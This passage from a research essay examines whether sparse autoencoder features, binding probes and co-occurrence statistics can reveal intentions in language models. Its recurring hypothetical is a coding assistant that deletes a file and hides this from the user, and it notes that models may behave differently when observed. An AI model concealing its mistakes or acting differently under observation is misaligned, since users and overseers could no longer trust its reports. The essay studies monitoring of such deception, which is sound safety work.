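Swapping the activations of two names along only the 50 strongest of H's 5,120 directions was enough to make the model swap the two people's countries. This worked even with three people, although H came from passages about two. Swapping along random subspaces failed at every size tested.

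The method reads out propositions by pairing each country, occupation or food with the name most similar to it in the binding subspace. Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They compared the results with the answers the model gave when asked about each person. The overlap score in the table is the number of propositions in both the true and recovered sets, divided by the number in at least one of them.

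| Passages | Probes: all six right | Probes: overlap | Asking: all six right | Asking: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Templates, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

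Many of the failures on stories came from detecting the wrong concepts. If the four concept probes made independent errors, all four would be right on about 68% of the stories, which leaves 13 percentage points for errors in pairing. But a correct list of concepts can leave out who goes with what. When Feng and colleagues used a random subspace for the pairing, the method got none of the template passages fully right, even though the concept probes were at least 99% accurate.

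The last two rows of the table are the most interesting for monitoring models. In both, the model's answers were wrong, but the probes still recovered many or most of the facts in the passage. However, the probes recovered the model's record of what it had read about two people, which tells us little about what the model intended to do.

The method is limited to a closed world of 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. In passages about three people, it has trouble telling the second from the third, and it fails when the names and attributes come in a nested order. It also never has to identify the relation, because a country always means LivesIn and a food always means LikesToEat.

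The most serious limit here is that the similarity measure is symmetric, so the user is exactly as similar to the assistant as the assistant is to the user. The measure might show that the two are part of the same deception, but it couldn't show which of them is the deceiver. That requires binding parties to roles, as tensor products do, and Feng and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Separate spaces for separate agents

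A model could also keep its information about the user in one part of activation space and its information about the assistant in another. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) found that small transformers (the kind of network used in language models) separate information about two artificial agents in a similar way. Each agent is a simple machine with a hidden state. It receives a symbol from the other agent, produces one of its own, and changes its state according to fixed probabilities. The transformer receives only the symbols and learns to predict the next one.

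An ideal predictor would keep a probability for each state that each agent might be in. Ehrlich and colleagues call these probabilities the predictor's beliefs about the agents, which need not have beliefs themselves. In the main experiment, linear probes recovered the beliefs about both agents almost perfectly from the transformer's final layer, where the belief about each agent occupied its own subspace. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with one from a different sequence, the transformer's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. Steering was harder with some other artificial processes.

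Tracking each agent separately takes far fewer dimensions than tracking every joint possibility. In one experiment, each agent had nine possible combinations of state and output. For N agents, separate tracking takes 8N dimensions, while joint tracking takes 9^N − 1. With five agents, that is 40 compared with 59,048. With three to five agents, the number of directions the transformers mainly used was close to 8N.

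The saving comes from leaving out how one person's state depends on another's. Suppose an observer is sure that exactly one of two people is lying but has no idea which. Separate records would give each person a 50% chance of lying, and they would be the same if each person had separately flipped a coin to decide whether to lie. Only a joint record can represent that exactly one of them is lying.

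Hiding part of the interaction can make a joint record necessary. When Ehrlich and colleagues removed one agent's symbols from the training data, an ideal predictor needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, and the transformers used an average of 27 directions instead of 16. Since real conversations leave out much of what people do and know, the records might not separate neatly in just those cases where someone is hiding something.

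These were small transformers trained on artificial data, so a commercial model may not have one subspace for the user and another for the assistant. If it did, an SAE might find a different "deceive" feature in each subspace. The active feature would then show who was deceiving, much as role-specific features do.

### Coding the combination separately

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that networks separately encode which features are present and how those features combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when it appears with "birthday" but anxiety when it appears with "diagnosis". An ordinary SAE only adds up features, so it would miss any effect that depends on two features being active together.

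To capture such effects, Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 features on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and added two components. One takes further weighted sums of the features, and the other multiplies the strengths of pairs of features. Training all three parts together reduced the reconstruction error by 41% compared with the SAE alone. It also roughly halved how much the model's predictions were distorted when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

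The results are weak evidence for the proposal, because most of the improvement came from the component that only adds. It reduced the distortion by 50.9% on its own, compared with 8.6% for the multiplying component alone and 51.9% for the two together. Claflin acknowledges that a much larger SAE might learn some of these combinations as ordinary features.

Claflin also reports that changing one "integration feature" had an effect on formal and emotional words that the separate effects of formality and emotion didn't explain (p = 0.027). This is a modest result for one feature in one small model. The feature's meaning is also unclear, since such features tended to activate most strongly on words like "that" or on punctuation.

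Even if Claflin is right, multiplying strengths doesn't show who does what. The product of "user" and "assistant" is the same in either order, as is the product of any other pair of the four features. Separating the two deceptions would require features that already specify roles, or some other source of order.

### What survives

The plain set version fails for any intention in which two parties could swap roles. The graded version also fails unless the feature strengths encode the roles, and these experiments give no evidence that they do. The single-feature version covers at most a few common intentions. A set of features could be enough only if the features themselves specify roles and the model is tracking only one deception.

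Only the structured version is still viable as a general account. There is good causal evidence that language models mark which person goes with which country, food or hobby. The evidence doesn't yet cover who is acting on whom, or intentions, so the structured version remains a hypothesis about the mental states that matter most here.

If binding works as Feng and Steinhardt describe, counting how often features are active together would not detect it. In their experiment, the model's answers reversed while the names and countries stayed the same. They didn't run an SAE, but one with features only for the names and countries should give the same list before and after the swap. Counting over a whole passage would have the same problem, because the features for "Alice", "Bob", "France" and "Thailand" are all active somewhere in it regardless of who lives where. An SAE might also learn features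 for the labels, but these could easily be described as something like "first person mentioned", and a researcher who kept only the features with interesting names would discard them. Chalmers suggests combining SAEs with binding probes, so that a log could record which concepts belong together as well as which are active.

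## Having an intention and representing one

A log that recorded which concepts belong together would show what a thought is about, but not whether the model has an intention or only represents one. For example, the log might show "assistant" bound to the role of deceiver and "user" to the role of deceived. The model might intend to deceive the user, or it might be reading a transcript in which some other assistant deceives some other user.

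### Whose intention is it?

Features labelled "concealment" and "mistake" could both be active in at least four situations:

- Text about the topic: the model summarizes an article on how companies cover up accidents.
- A character's intention: the model writes a story in which a butler hides a broken vase from his employer.
- A user's intention: the user wants help wording an email so that a client won't notice a missed deadline.
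- The model's own intention: the coding assistant leaves the deleted file out of its summary so that the user won't find out.

The hypothesis is about the model's own intention, which is probably the rarest of these in ordinary use.

Representing people's intentions should help a language model predict what they write, because what people write depends on what they are trying to do. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) gives evidence that models do represent these intentions. In six models from four families, a probe could identify what the sender of a message was trying to accomplish, even when the sender never stated it. The probe could do this several layers before the purpose began to drive the output. Some models represented the purpose but responded only to the literal message, which shows that a model can represent a user's intention without acting on it. Steering could get these models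 to act on the purpose.

A character's intention is harder to separate from the model's own because it also directs the output. The butler lies in the story because of his plan, but that plan should affect only the story. If the user pauses the story and asks what happened to the vase, a model that is merely writing fiction will say that the butler broke it. In contrast, the assistant's own intention to hide the deleted file should carry over from the summary to its later answers and tool use.

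I don't think it matters much for a functional account that the assistant is also a character the model learned to play in training. If a state controls what happens to real files and what real users are told, it functions as an intention, whether we attribute it to the model or to the character.

One can also make the opposite mistake and miss an intention that is there. Chalmers's point that a system can be sycophantic without the concept of sycophancy applies to deception too. The assistant could have the goal of keeping the user from finding out, and act on it, without classifying what it is doing as deception. A "deception" feature is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an intention to deceive.

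Some evidence suggests that models can distinguish text they have read from their own earlier internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers injected the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and examined what the model reported about its own state. In some scenarios, models detected the injected concept and named it correctly. They could also, to some extent, recall earlier internal representations and distinguish them from text in the input. If that ability is reliable, something in the activations must mark the difference, and researchers could look for it. However, detecting an injected concept is very different from having an intention.

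### What an intention has to do

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines intention as "choice with commitment", a phrase it takes from Cohen and Levesque (1990). Intending differs from wanting, since people often intend to exercise when they don't want to. It also differs from expecting, since people don't intend every side effect they foresee. An assistant limited to a two-sentence summary might expect, but not intend, that the user will miss the deletion.

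On the usual account, which draws heavily on the philosopher Michael Bratman, an intention has four functions. It directs action to make the world match it, whereas a belief is supposed to match the world. It settles a choice between options that might all be attractive. It persists until the agent has carried it out or has a good reason to reconsider. It also organizes means to an end, by prompting the agent to work out the steps and by ruling out conflicting plans.

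If the coding assistant intends to hide the deletion, it should stop weighing whether to confess and keep hiding the deletion for the rest of the session unless something changes. It should find a way to do this, perhaps by leaving the file out of the summary, and it shouldn't also plan to attach a complete record of its commands.

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, applies a similar list to language models in *Intention-like representations in language models?*. He explains the paper in *Iwan Williams*, an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. He combines settling and persisting under the name "commitment" and adds two marks, variation in time span and in level of detail. Human intentions can concern the next second or a retirement decades away, and they can be as detailed as a dance step or as vague as getting a well-paid job.

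Williams tests two kinds of internal representation against this list. One is the function vector, which Todd and colleagues discovered by studying how models pick up a task from examples. Given "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model continues with "down". The researchers found the components of the model that contributed most to success on a task, averaged each component's output over many examples, and added the averages. The sum seems to represent the task itself. When they inserted the vector for opposites while a model was processing the word "common" with no examples, the model produced "rare".

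The other candidate is the output feature, a feature whose main effect is to make a certain response more likely. Williams's verdicts are mixed:

| Mark of intention | What it requires | Williams's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state works to bring about what it represents | Some evidence, depending on what "function" means |
| Distance in time | The aim can be near or far off | Fairly strong case over short stretches of text |
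| Abstraction | The aim can leave details open | Fairly strong case |
| Commitment | The state settles a choice, fits with other intentions and resists reconsideration | Weakest case |
| Planning | The state shapes the means and constrains other plans | Fairly strong case for output features |

In a minimal sense of "function", a state has a directive function if it causes the behaviour it represents, and both candidates do that. In a richer sense, a function is what something is *supposed* to do because of its history, as the heart is supposed to pump blood because doing so helped our ancestors survive. Much of a language model's training consists of predicting existing text without generating any, so its ability to direct output could be a side effect of its ability to predict. Later training, which rewards models for text they generate, might supply the history needed for a directive function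 in the richer sense. The same representation could also be directive at one moment and descriptive at another, because a model reading a long prompt isn't yet choosing any words.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask the broader question of whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions at all. They look for internal representations and stable dispositions to act, and they think the evidence for representations is strong. For example, researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and probes could classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

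Goldstein and Levinstein regard it as an open question whether language models act on intentions. Coding agents break a goal into steps, write out a plan and revise it when tests fail, which looks like acting on an intention. But users supply the agents' goals, nothing carries over from one session to the next, and training may have produced a loose collection of tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat, because small changes in wording can lead a model to behave very differently. They reply that each session might be a separate agent with its own goals, or that the variation might hide a stable goal such as pleasing the user.

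These worries are weaker for the intention to hide a mistake than for lasting beliefs and values. A session is long enough for the assistant to delete a file and cover up the deletion. The user asked for the code but not for the cover-up, so that goal doesn't simply come from the prompt. Instability still matters. If the assistant hides the deletion when the user writes "summarize your work" but admits it when the user writes "summarize what you did", it is hard to say that the assistant had settled on hiding anything.

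Other philosophers argue more confidently for or against AI models having intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. Williams and five co-authors, in *Artificial Artists and their Intentions* (listed on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams*), argue that the three kinds of intention philosophers have thought necessary for making art may all arise in some generative models.

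### The planned rhyme

The best-known candidate for an intention made of features comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), which also traced the Dallas example. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

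The model might have chosen a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. To find out, the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but imitates the parts of the model that process each token separately instead of rebuilding activation vectors. They then traced which of the transcoder's 30 million features had influenced which others.

At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for rhyming with "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then made "rabbit" more likely at the end of the line. They also influenced the word "like", through features that are active before comparisons.

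Several interventions support this account. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that the line ended in "jaguar" when the researchers suppressed the rhyming feature, and in "habit" when they suppressed "rabbit" instead. The middle of the line also changed to lead up to the new word. In a random sample of 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the injected word.

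The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, they don't know whether the model hadn't planned a word or the transcoder had failed to capture the plan. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. But the experiments are convincing evidence that a model can represent a word before writing it and use that representation to choose the words leading up to it.

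The "rabbit" features do well on two criteria for intention, directing action and organizing means, because they change both the last word of a line and the words leading up to it. They may also be somewhat abstract. One line written with "rabbit" injected ended in "a timid hare", which suggests that the features can represent the animal as well as the word.

The planning features were active only at the line break, and steering towards "green" at any other token had no effect on the final word. Later tokens can still draw on the activations at the line break, so the plan persists without the features being active again. A list of the features active on the word "starving" would therefore not include the plan. Steering at other tokens may have failed because the choice of word was already fixed, but it could equally have failed because later tokens don't draw on the positions where the researchers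 inserted a plan.

Williams thinks the model's features don't settle a choice the way an intention should. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and both influenced what the model wrote. A person can want to visit both Denmark and Thailand next week, but shouldn't intend to spend the whole week in each. Williams also points out that the model finally picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so it will sometimes write something else even when "rabbit" is the most likely word.

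I don't think the randomness shows much. Chance at the last step could divert a choice that was already settled, as a slip of the tongue does. The competing features are a better reason, but Friedman and Duede (2026) have a reply in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. People often keep a Plan B in mind and carry out Plan A in a way that leaves Plan B open. "Habit" might be the model's Plan B.

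The suppression result fits the reply that "habit" was a fallback, since removing "rabbit" led the model to switch to "habit" and write a line that suited it. The result would also fit two competing candidates, with the weaker one taking over once the stronger was removed. A fallback should have little effect on the line while the first plan is working, so researchers could test for one by removing "habit" while "rabbit" is strong and seeing how much the line changes.

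The model may also fall short by keeping a planned word that doesn't serve its purpose. One poem began with a line ending in "light", and after the researchers injected "green", the model completed it with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". A planned word is supposed to serve the rhyme, and someone who chose "green" for that reason would drop it on noticing that it doesn't rhyme with "light". This is only suggestive, since the researchers forced the word on the model, and the model might handle its own plans more sensibly.

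The "green" feature, which Lindsey and colleagues found in a separate poem, is the most useful evidence for comparing the four versions of the hypothesis. It is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings, so the same feature can be active when the model reads the word and when it plans to write it. The single-feature version would require a feature that is active only during planning, and no feature in this experiment was. The "rabbit" plan involved several features, but the researchers grouped them by hand because they had related meanings, so they are closer to several features for one concept than to a combination of different concepts.

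The feature seems to have been part of a plan because of where it was active and what it later influenced. That favours the structured version, though the relation here is closer to Chalmers's idea of binding a content to a "goal" feature than to the binding of people to roles. In the poem, the position at the line break may have taken the place of the "goal" feature.

### Single directions and shared workspaces

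Some work on mental states in language models, such as Anthropic's 2026 work on emotion concepts, uses a single direction for each state instead of sparse features. The general method for finding a direction is to average the activations on text that involves an emotion and subtract the average on text that doesn't.

This looks like support for the idea that one state is one feature. But a direction found by contrast can be a mixture of many features. If an SAE rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of feature directions, the contrast is

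v = Σ (a_i − b_i) d_i + e

where d_i is the direction of feature i, a_i and b_i are its average strengths on the two kinds of text, and e is whatever the SAE leaves out. Every feature that is more active on one kind of text than on the other contributes to v.

Suppose the "sadness" feature has an average strength of 3 on sad passages and the "loneliness" feature has an average of 2, both average zero on the other passages, and nothing else differs. If the two features' directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the contrast v is 3 times the "sadness" direction plus 2 times the "loneliness" direction. Researchers read the state from a new activation vector by taking its dot product with v. A passage with "sadness" at 4 and "loneliness" at 0 scores 12, the same as a passage with "sadness" at 2 and "loneliness" at 3.

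The emotion work supports using one direction as a practical indicator, but it doesn't show whether that direction corresponds to one feature or several. If the score along that direction is a good measure of the state, that is evidence against the set version, because a high score doesn't require every feature to be active. The graded version fits better, since it could require only that a weighted sum of the features' strengths pass some threshold. Directions found by contrasting passages also leave open whose state they represent. Until someone shows otherwise, a direction built from passages about sad people should be treated as representing sadness in the text.

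Another Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and others (July 2026), draws on global workspace theory from cognitive science. According to this theory, the mind has a central hub of limited capacity, and what enters the hub becomes available to many specialized processes. The paper claims that the representations a model can put into words form something similar. This claim is about which representations are widely available, so it doesn't favour either account of how a mental state is represented, as one direction or as a set of features.

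The idea of a workspace could still help explain what an intention needs. If the assistant intends to hide the deletion, that intention has to reach the processes that write the summary, answer questions and choose commands. Four features that each influenced a different process would be a poor candidate for a single intention, even if they were always active together. But being in a workspace can't be what makes an intention the model's own, because a model can also put into words what a user intends or what a butler in a story is planning.

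### Whether behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede accept that interpretability research can be useful but doubt that its usual method can identify mental states. In that method, researchers list what a belief or an intention does, find an internal representation that does those things, and conclude that the model has the state. Friedman and Duede argue that this can't rule out rival explanations unless researchers also observe the model's behavior in many different settings.

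Philosophers distinguish belief from what Bratman calls acceptance. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of the trial, and reason and act on that basis, without believing it. Both states guide behaviour and both have to be fairly consistent, so a probe that detects what a model treats as true could be detecting either. Philosophers tell them apart by changing the situation, because belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake.

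They also borrow an example from neuroscience. Researchers had studied how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals by applying them to the whole fish. The researchers realized only after watching the fish hunt that whole-body signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce signals in a small area. When they applied localized signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. Similarly, a researcher who knew the coding assistant only from single prompts might never see the circumstances in which hiding a mistake matters.

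I think this is right about static evidence. We can't tell from a list of active features in one run whether a model intends to hide a deletion or has only a passing thought about doing so. But the objection has less force against interventions, because they produce behaviour. Injecting "green" and reading the line that follows is a behavioural test under conditions that no prompt could produce. Behaviour can also be ambiguous, since an assistant that omits the deletion to save space could write the same summary as one that omits it to avoid blame. Friedman and Duede themselves point out that models' descriptions of their own workings are often misleading and that models may act differently when they detect that someone is observing them. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in favour of looking inside models because there is less behavioural evidence about them than about people, but researchers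 have complete access to their internals.

It makes sense to use evidence from both behaviour and internal representations. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for doing this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They test it on a language model that moves through a grid towards a goal, comparing its moves with the best possible ones on grids of different sizes and analysing its internal representations. Reaching a square on a grid is much simpler than deceiving someone, but the same combination of evidence could work for both.

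Intentions also have their own behavioural test. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a definition from Ward and colleagues under which, roughly, a system intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour once that outcome is guaranteed. Suppose a user reports a heart attack and the model advises calling an ambulance. If the model gives different advice when told that an ambulance is already coming, then getting the user to call one was part of its aim.

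Researchers could guarantee that the user won't learn about the deleted file, for example by telling the coding assistant that only an automated archive will receive the summary. If the assistant now mentions the file, its earlier omission was probably meant to keep the user from finding out. If it still leaves the file out, a preference for short summaries becomes more likely. The researchers could then check whether the suspected combination of features disappears when the assistant no longer hides anything.

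### When several attributions fit

Even a complete record of a system's behaviour might not determine what it believes and intends. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised this problem about translation, and Donald Davidson developed it for the interpretation of people. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a conference abstract, applies it to Chalmers's proposal for thought logging. If a system's attitudes are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour and internal organization, several incompatible sets of attitudes might do so equally well. A thought log would then partly reflect the choices of whoever wrote it.

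The problem arises because beliefs and desires produce behaviour together, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. The assistant might omit the deletion because it believes the user would be angry and it wants to avoid blame, or because it believes the user would be upset over nothing and it wants to spare the user's feelings.

The abstract gives two ways to avoid this problem. One is to find stricter constraints on interpretation, such as a demanding standard of rationality. The other is to give up the view that attitudes are whatever best makes sense of the system. Representationalists can take the second option because they hold that attitudes are internal states with the right content and causal role. On their view, there is a fact about which internal state led to the omission, even if both explanations fit what the assistant did.

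Examining the model's features doesn't automatically remove the ambiguity, though. Someone who thinks the assistant is being kind could relabel the "concealment" feature as "tact", and both labels might fit the passages on which it is most active. Further tests can help distinguish the two interpretations, which imply different behavior when the user writes "I'd rather hear bad news straight away", or when the deleted file turns out to be vital. They also differ on which features, if ablated, would make the assistant confess. Tests like these should settle most of the disagreements that matter for monitoring a model, because those disagreements are about what the model would do next.

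Some ambiguity may remain after every possible test. Two attributions that agree about all behaviour and all interventions would be equally useful for prediction, so either would be enough for the indicator and causal readings. The ambiguity would be a problem for the constitutive reading if attitudes really are matters of interpretation, because there would then be no fact about which of the two intentions the combination was.

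## Measuring which features are active together

Researchers who suspect that several features make up an intention need to count how often those features are active together and estimate how often they would be even if they didn't make up an intention. The estimate is harder than the count, because two features can also be active together when much of the text is about one topic or when the model still represents several readings of a word.

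### Four measures

Suppose a researcher runs a model and its SAE over N tokens. Feature i is active on n_i of them, feature j on n_j, and both on n_ij. There are four common measures of how strongly they go together:

- Joint frequency is n_ij / N, the share of tokens on which both are active.
- Lift is n_ij × N / (n_i × n_j), the number of tokens with both features divided by the number we would expect if the features were independent. A lift of 1 is no better than chance.
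- Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the lift. In base 2, it is 0 at chance and goes up by 1 each time the lift doubles.
- Jaccard overlap is n_ij / (n_i + n_j − n_ij), the number of tokens with both features divided by the number with at least one. It runs from 0 to 1.

In an invented sample of 1,000,000 tokens, "concealment" is active on 2,000, "rule-breaking" on 5,000, and both on 400. If the features were independent, we would expect both to be active on 2,000 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 10 tokens. So the lift is 400 / 10 = 40, and the PMI is about 5.3. But the Jaccard overlap is 400 / 6,600, or about 0.06.

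"Concealment" and "rule-breaking" are active together far more often than chance would explain, so they look strongly linked by one measure. They look weakly linked by the other because "concealment" is active without "rule-breaking" on 1,600 of its 2,000 tokens. Both measures are correct, since the features are related but often active separately.

Rare features distort both measures. Two features that are each active once in the sample, on the same token, have a lift of 1,000,000. Jaccard overlap tends to be too low for rare features. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) checks for this by comparing each feature with 20 random token sets of the same size. The random sets routinely fell below the cut-off for a meaningful overlap, so a low score may only mean that a feature is rare. Unequal frequencies also limit Jaccard overlap. Even if "rule-breaking" were active on every "concealment"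 token, the overlap would be only 0.4.

Some researchers therefore adjust the measures. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a normalized PMI, which reaches 1 when two features are only ever active together. The invented pair would score 0.47. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses a measure that also counts how often each feature is active alone and how often neither is active. It keeps the top 1% of pairs and gets 814 clusters of at least four features each.

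### How the threshold and the window change the result

Weak activations match their labels less well, so many researchers count a feature as active only above a threshold greater than zero. Suppose a higher threshold leaves "concealment" active on 1,000 tokens, "rule-breaking" on 2,500 and both on 150. We would now expect 2.5 tokens with both by chance, so the lift rises from 40 to 60, while the Jaccard overlap falls from 0.061 to 0.045. Raising the threshold therefore makes the link look stronger or weaker, depending on which measure the researcher reports.

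A threshold can also hide real combinations. In a comment on *Broken Latents*, a blog post about feature co-occurrence, Matthew Clarke points out that when a general feature and a more specific one are active together, each has roughly half its usual strength. Two features that normally reach 2 would then drop to 1, and a threshold of 1.5 would leave both out of the count on the tokens where they are active together.

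The span of text within which features count as active together matters even more. Some researchers count features as co-active only on the same token, while Jiang and colleagues use whole documents. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for features involved in reasoning by examining words such as "maybe" and "wait", along with the two tokens before and the three after. They included these neighbouring tokens because a feature involved in a change of mind may be active just before or after the word.

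Suppose we divide the million tokens into 4,000 passages of 250 tokens each. "Concealment" is active somewhere in 500 passages, "rule-breaking" in 1,000, and both in 350. We would expect 125 by chance, so the lift is 2.8, down from 40 for single tokens. The Jaccard overlap rises from 0.06 to 0.30. Lifts from windows of different sizes are not comparable, because features that are active in a large share of windows can't have a high lift. In this example, the maximum lift is 4 for passages and 200 for single tokens.

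Neither a one-token window nor a 250-token window is right for every claim. A one-token window could miss a state whose parts are active at different moments. Claude's plan to write "rabbit", for example, was active at the line break but not on the words that led up to the rhyme. If a 250-token passage includes a user who breaks a rule and a butler who conceals a vase, features for rule-breaking and concealment could count as active together even though they concern different people.

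### When the topic explains the overlap

A lift of 40 can arise largely because both features are more common in the same kind of text. Suppose 20,000 of the million tokens are crime fiction, and these hold 1,800 of the 2,000 "concealment" activations and 4,000 of the 5,000 "rule-breaking" ones. If the features were independent within crime fiction, we would expect both on 1,800 × 4,000 / 20,000 = 360 tokens. Under the same assumption, the rest of the text adds about 0.2. The expected total is then about 360 instead of 10, and the lift falls to 1.1.

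Both features are still active on 40 more tokens than we would expect. If tokens were independent, this excess would be about 2.5 standard deviations, which is suggestive. But neighbouring tokens often share active features, so all 40 could come from one long scene.

Real co-occurrence data have a lot of this kind of structure. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the roughly 16,000 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B by how often they were active in the same block of 256 tokens. They used 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The broadest groups matched kinds of document. With two groups, one was active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group mostly split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers.

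Jiang and colleagues found the same thing for particular pairs. In 5,000 documents from the Pile, features for questions and answers tended to be active in the same documents as features for software, and features for biography in the same documents as features for lists of categories. They read the documents and found that this was because the Pile contains a lot of StackExchange, a question-and-answer site popular with programmers, and a lot of Wikipedia, where biographies list their categories. In another test, they planted ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones, and their method found the combinations. But the method finds correlations in the data set, which need not be units in the model's processing.

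If a researcher corrects for topic using topics as narrow as "someone hides a broken rule", both features may be active throughout the topic. The lift within it would then be close to 1 even if the pair did make up a mental state. Researchers would do better to compare texts on the same topic that differ in the state itself, such as coding sessions in which the assistant hides a deletion and sessions in which it reports one.

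### Too many combinations to search

There are so many possible combinations of features that it is easy to find one that seems to fit. An SAE with 34 million features has about 6.6 × 10²¹ possible triples. Even if only 12 million of the features are in use, there are about 2.9 × 10²⁰. A single token with 100 active features has 161,700 triples, so someone who already believes that the assistant is hiding something can probably find three features whose labels support that belief.

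Even with several transcripts, many combinations of features can match a behavior by chance. Suppose the assistant hid a mistake in five transcripts and admitted one in five others. Suppose also that 1,000 features each have an 80% chance of being active somewhere in any transcript, independently of each other and of what the assistant did. All three features in a given triple are then active in about half the transcripts (0.8³ = 0.512). The chance that this happens in all five transcripts where the assistant hid a mistake and in none of the others is about 1 in 1,000. But 1,000 features make about 166 million triples, so around 160,000 of them would separate the two groups perfectly by chance.

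Testing on held-out transcripts, which played no part in choosing the triple, removes most of these lucky triples. Each has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of also fitting ten new transcripts. About 160 would still pass, so the researcher also has to choose one set, or very few, before looking at the new transcripts. The new transcripts should come from different conversations, because two halves of one conversation share a topic and a style.

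A permutation baseline measures how well the search can do by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels "hid" and "owned up" among the transcripts, repeats the whole search, and records the best result, then repeats this process many times. In the example, almost every shuffle would also produce perfect triples, so finding one with the real labels would be no evidence that its features are related to hiding or owning up.

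A shuffle test has to be designed for the explanation it is meant to rule out. Li and colleagues tested whether features that are active together also have similar directions. They grouped the features once by co-occurrence and once by direction, and the two groupings matched 954 standard deviations better than they did with shuffled labels. The match is therefore not due to chance, but genre could still explain it, because shuffling all the labels breaks up the genres too. To test the crime fiction explanation, a researcher would shuffle activations only within each topic, which keeps the topics intact and removes any other link between the features.

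An ordinary study can involve a lot of selection. Galichin and colleagues, for example, scored 65,536 features of an SAE for a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, took the top 200, and kept the 46 that looked right when they read examples. They then steered with each feature and used accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, to pick the most promising ones. The gains they report on MATH-500 are therefore weak evidence. Their results on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, are more convincing. Six of the seven features they report raised the GPQA Diamond score from 50% to between 51% and 54%.

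### Clusters in two small models

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom measured co-occurrence directly in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. For one layer of GPT-2 Small, they used seven SAEs of different sizes, from 768 features to 49,152. They counted features as co-active only on the same token, with a threshold of 1.5 for GPT-2 Small, and built clusters as follows:

1. Compute the Jaccard overlap of each pair of features.
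2. Draw a graph in which each feature is a point and each overlap is a link.
3. Remove weak links, choosing the cut-off so that the largest connected group has at most 200 features.
4. Treat the remaining groups as clusters and any feature without links as isolated.
5. Collect text that activates a cluster and plot the strengths of its features, to see what they represent together.

Most features were independent, but "a small fraction" formed clusters whose members were active together more often than chance would predict. Many other pairs were active together less often than chance. The fraction in clusters depends heavily on the cut-off for linking two features, which was set by a limit on cluster size rather than a test of which links were real. The fraction therefore doesn't estimate how much of a model's processing relies on combinations.

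Clusters also became smaller and rarer as the SAEs grew. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small SAE might have one feature for "red" and another for "circle", while a large one could have a single feature for "red circle". If so, some combinations exist only because the SAE has too few features. An intention that looks like a set of features in one SAE could be a single feature in a larger SAE trained on the same model.

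Some clusters combine meanings. One cluster in Gemma 2 2B had a feature for "some of" and another for "all of", and both were active on phrases in between. As the first weakened and the second strengthened, the phrases went from "many of" to "almost all of". The graded version predicts this pattern, though a quantity is much simpler than an intention.

A cluster of features in GPT-2 Small had one for each day of the week and another that looked like a second feature for Tuesday. When Clarke and colleagues plotted the cluster, they found that this extra feature was active alongside any of the others when the word had no space in front of it. Reading the examples that most activated the extra feature would not have revealed this, because its contribution was only visible in combination with the other features.

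Other clusters mark ambiguity. GPT-2 Small had five features for the word "how", and different ones were active in "How did you guys meet?" and "how difficult this issue is". When the phrase could be either a question or part of a statement, as in "how I train you", the activation was spread over several features. Gemma 2 2B had a similar cluster for possessives, with different features for named people, people in general (such as "the buyer") and things.

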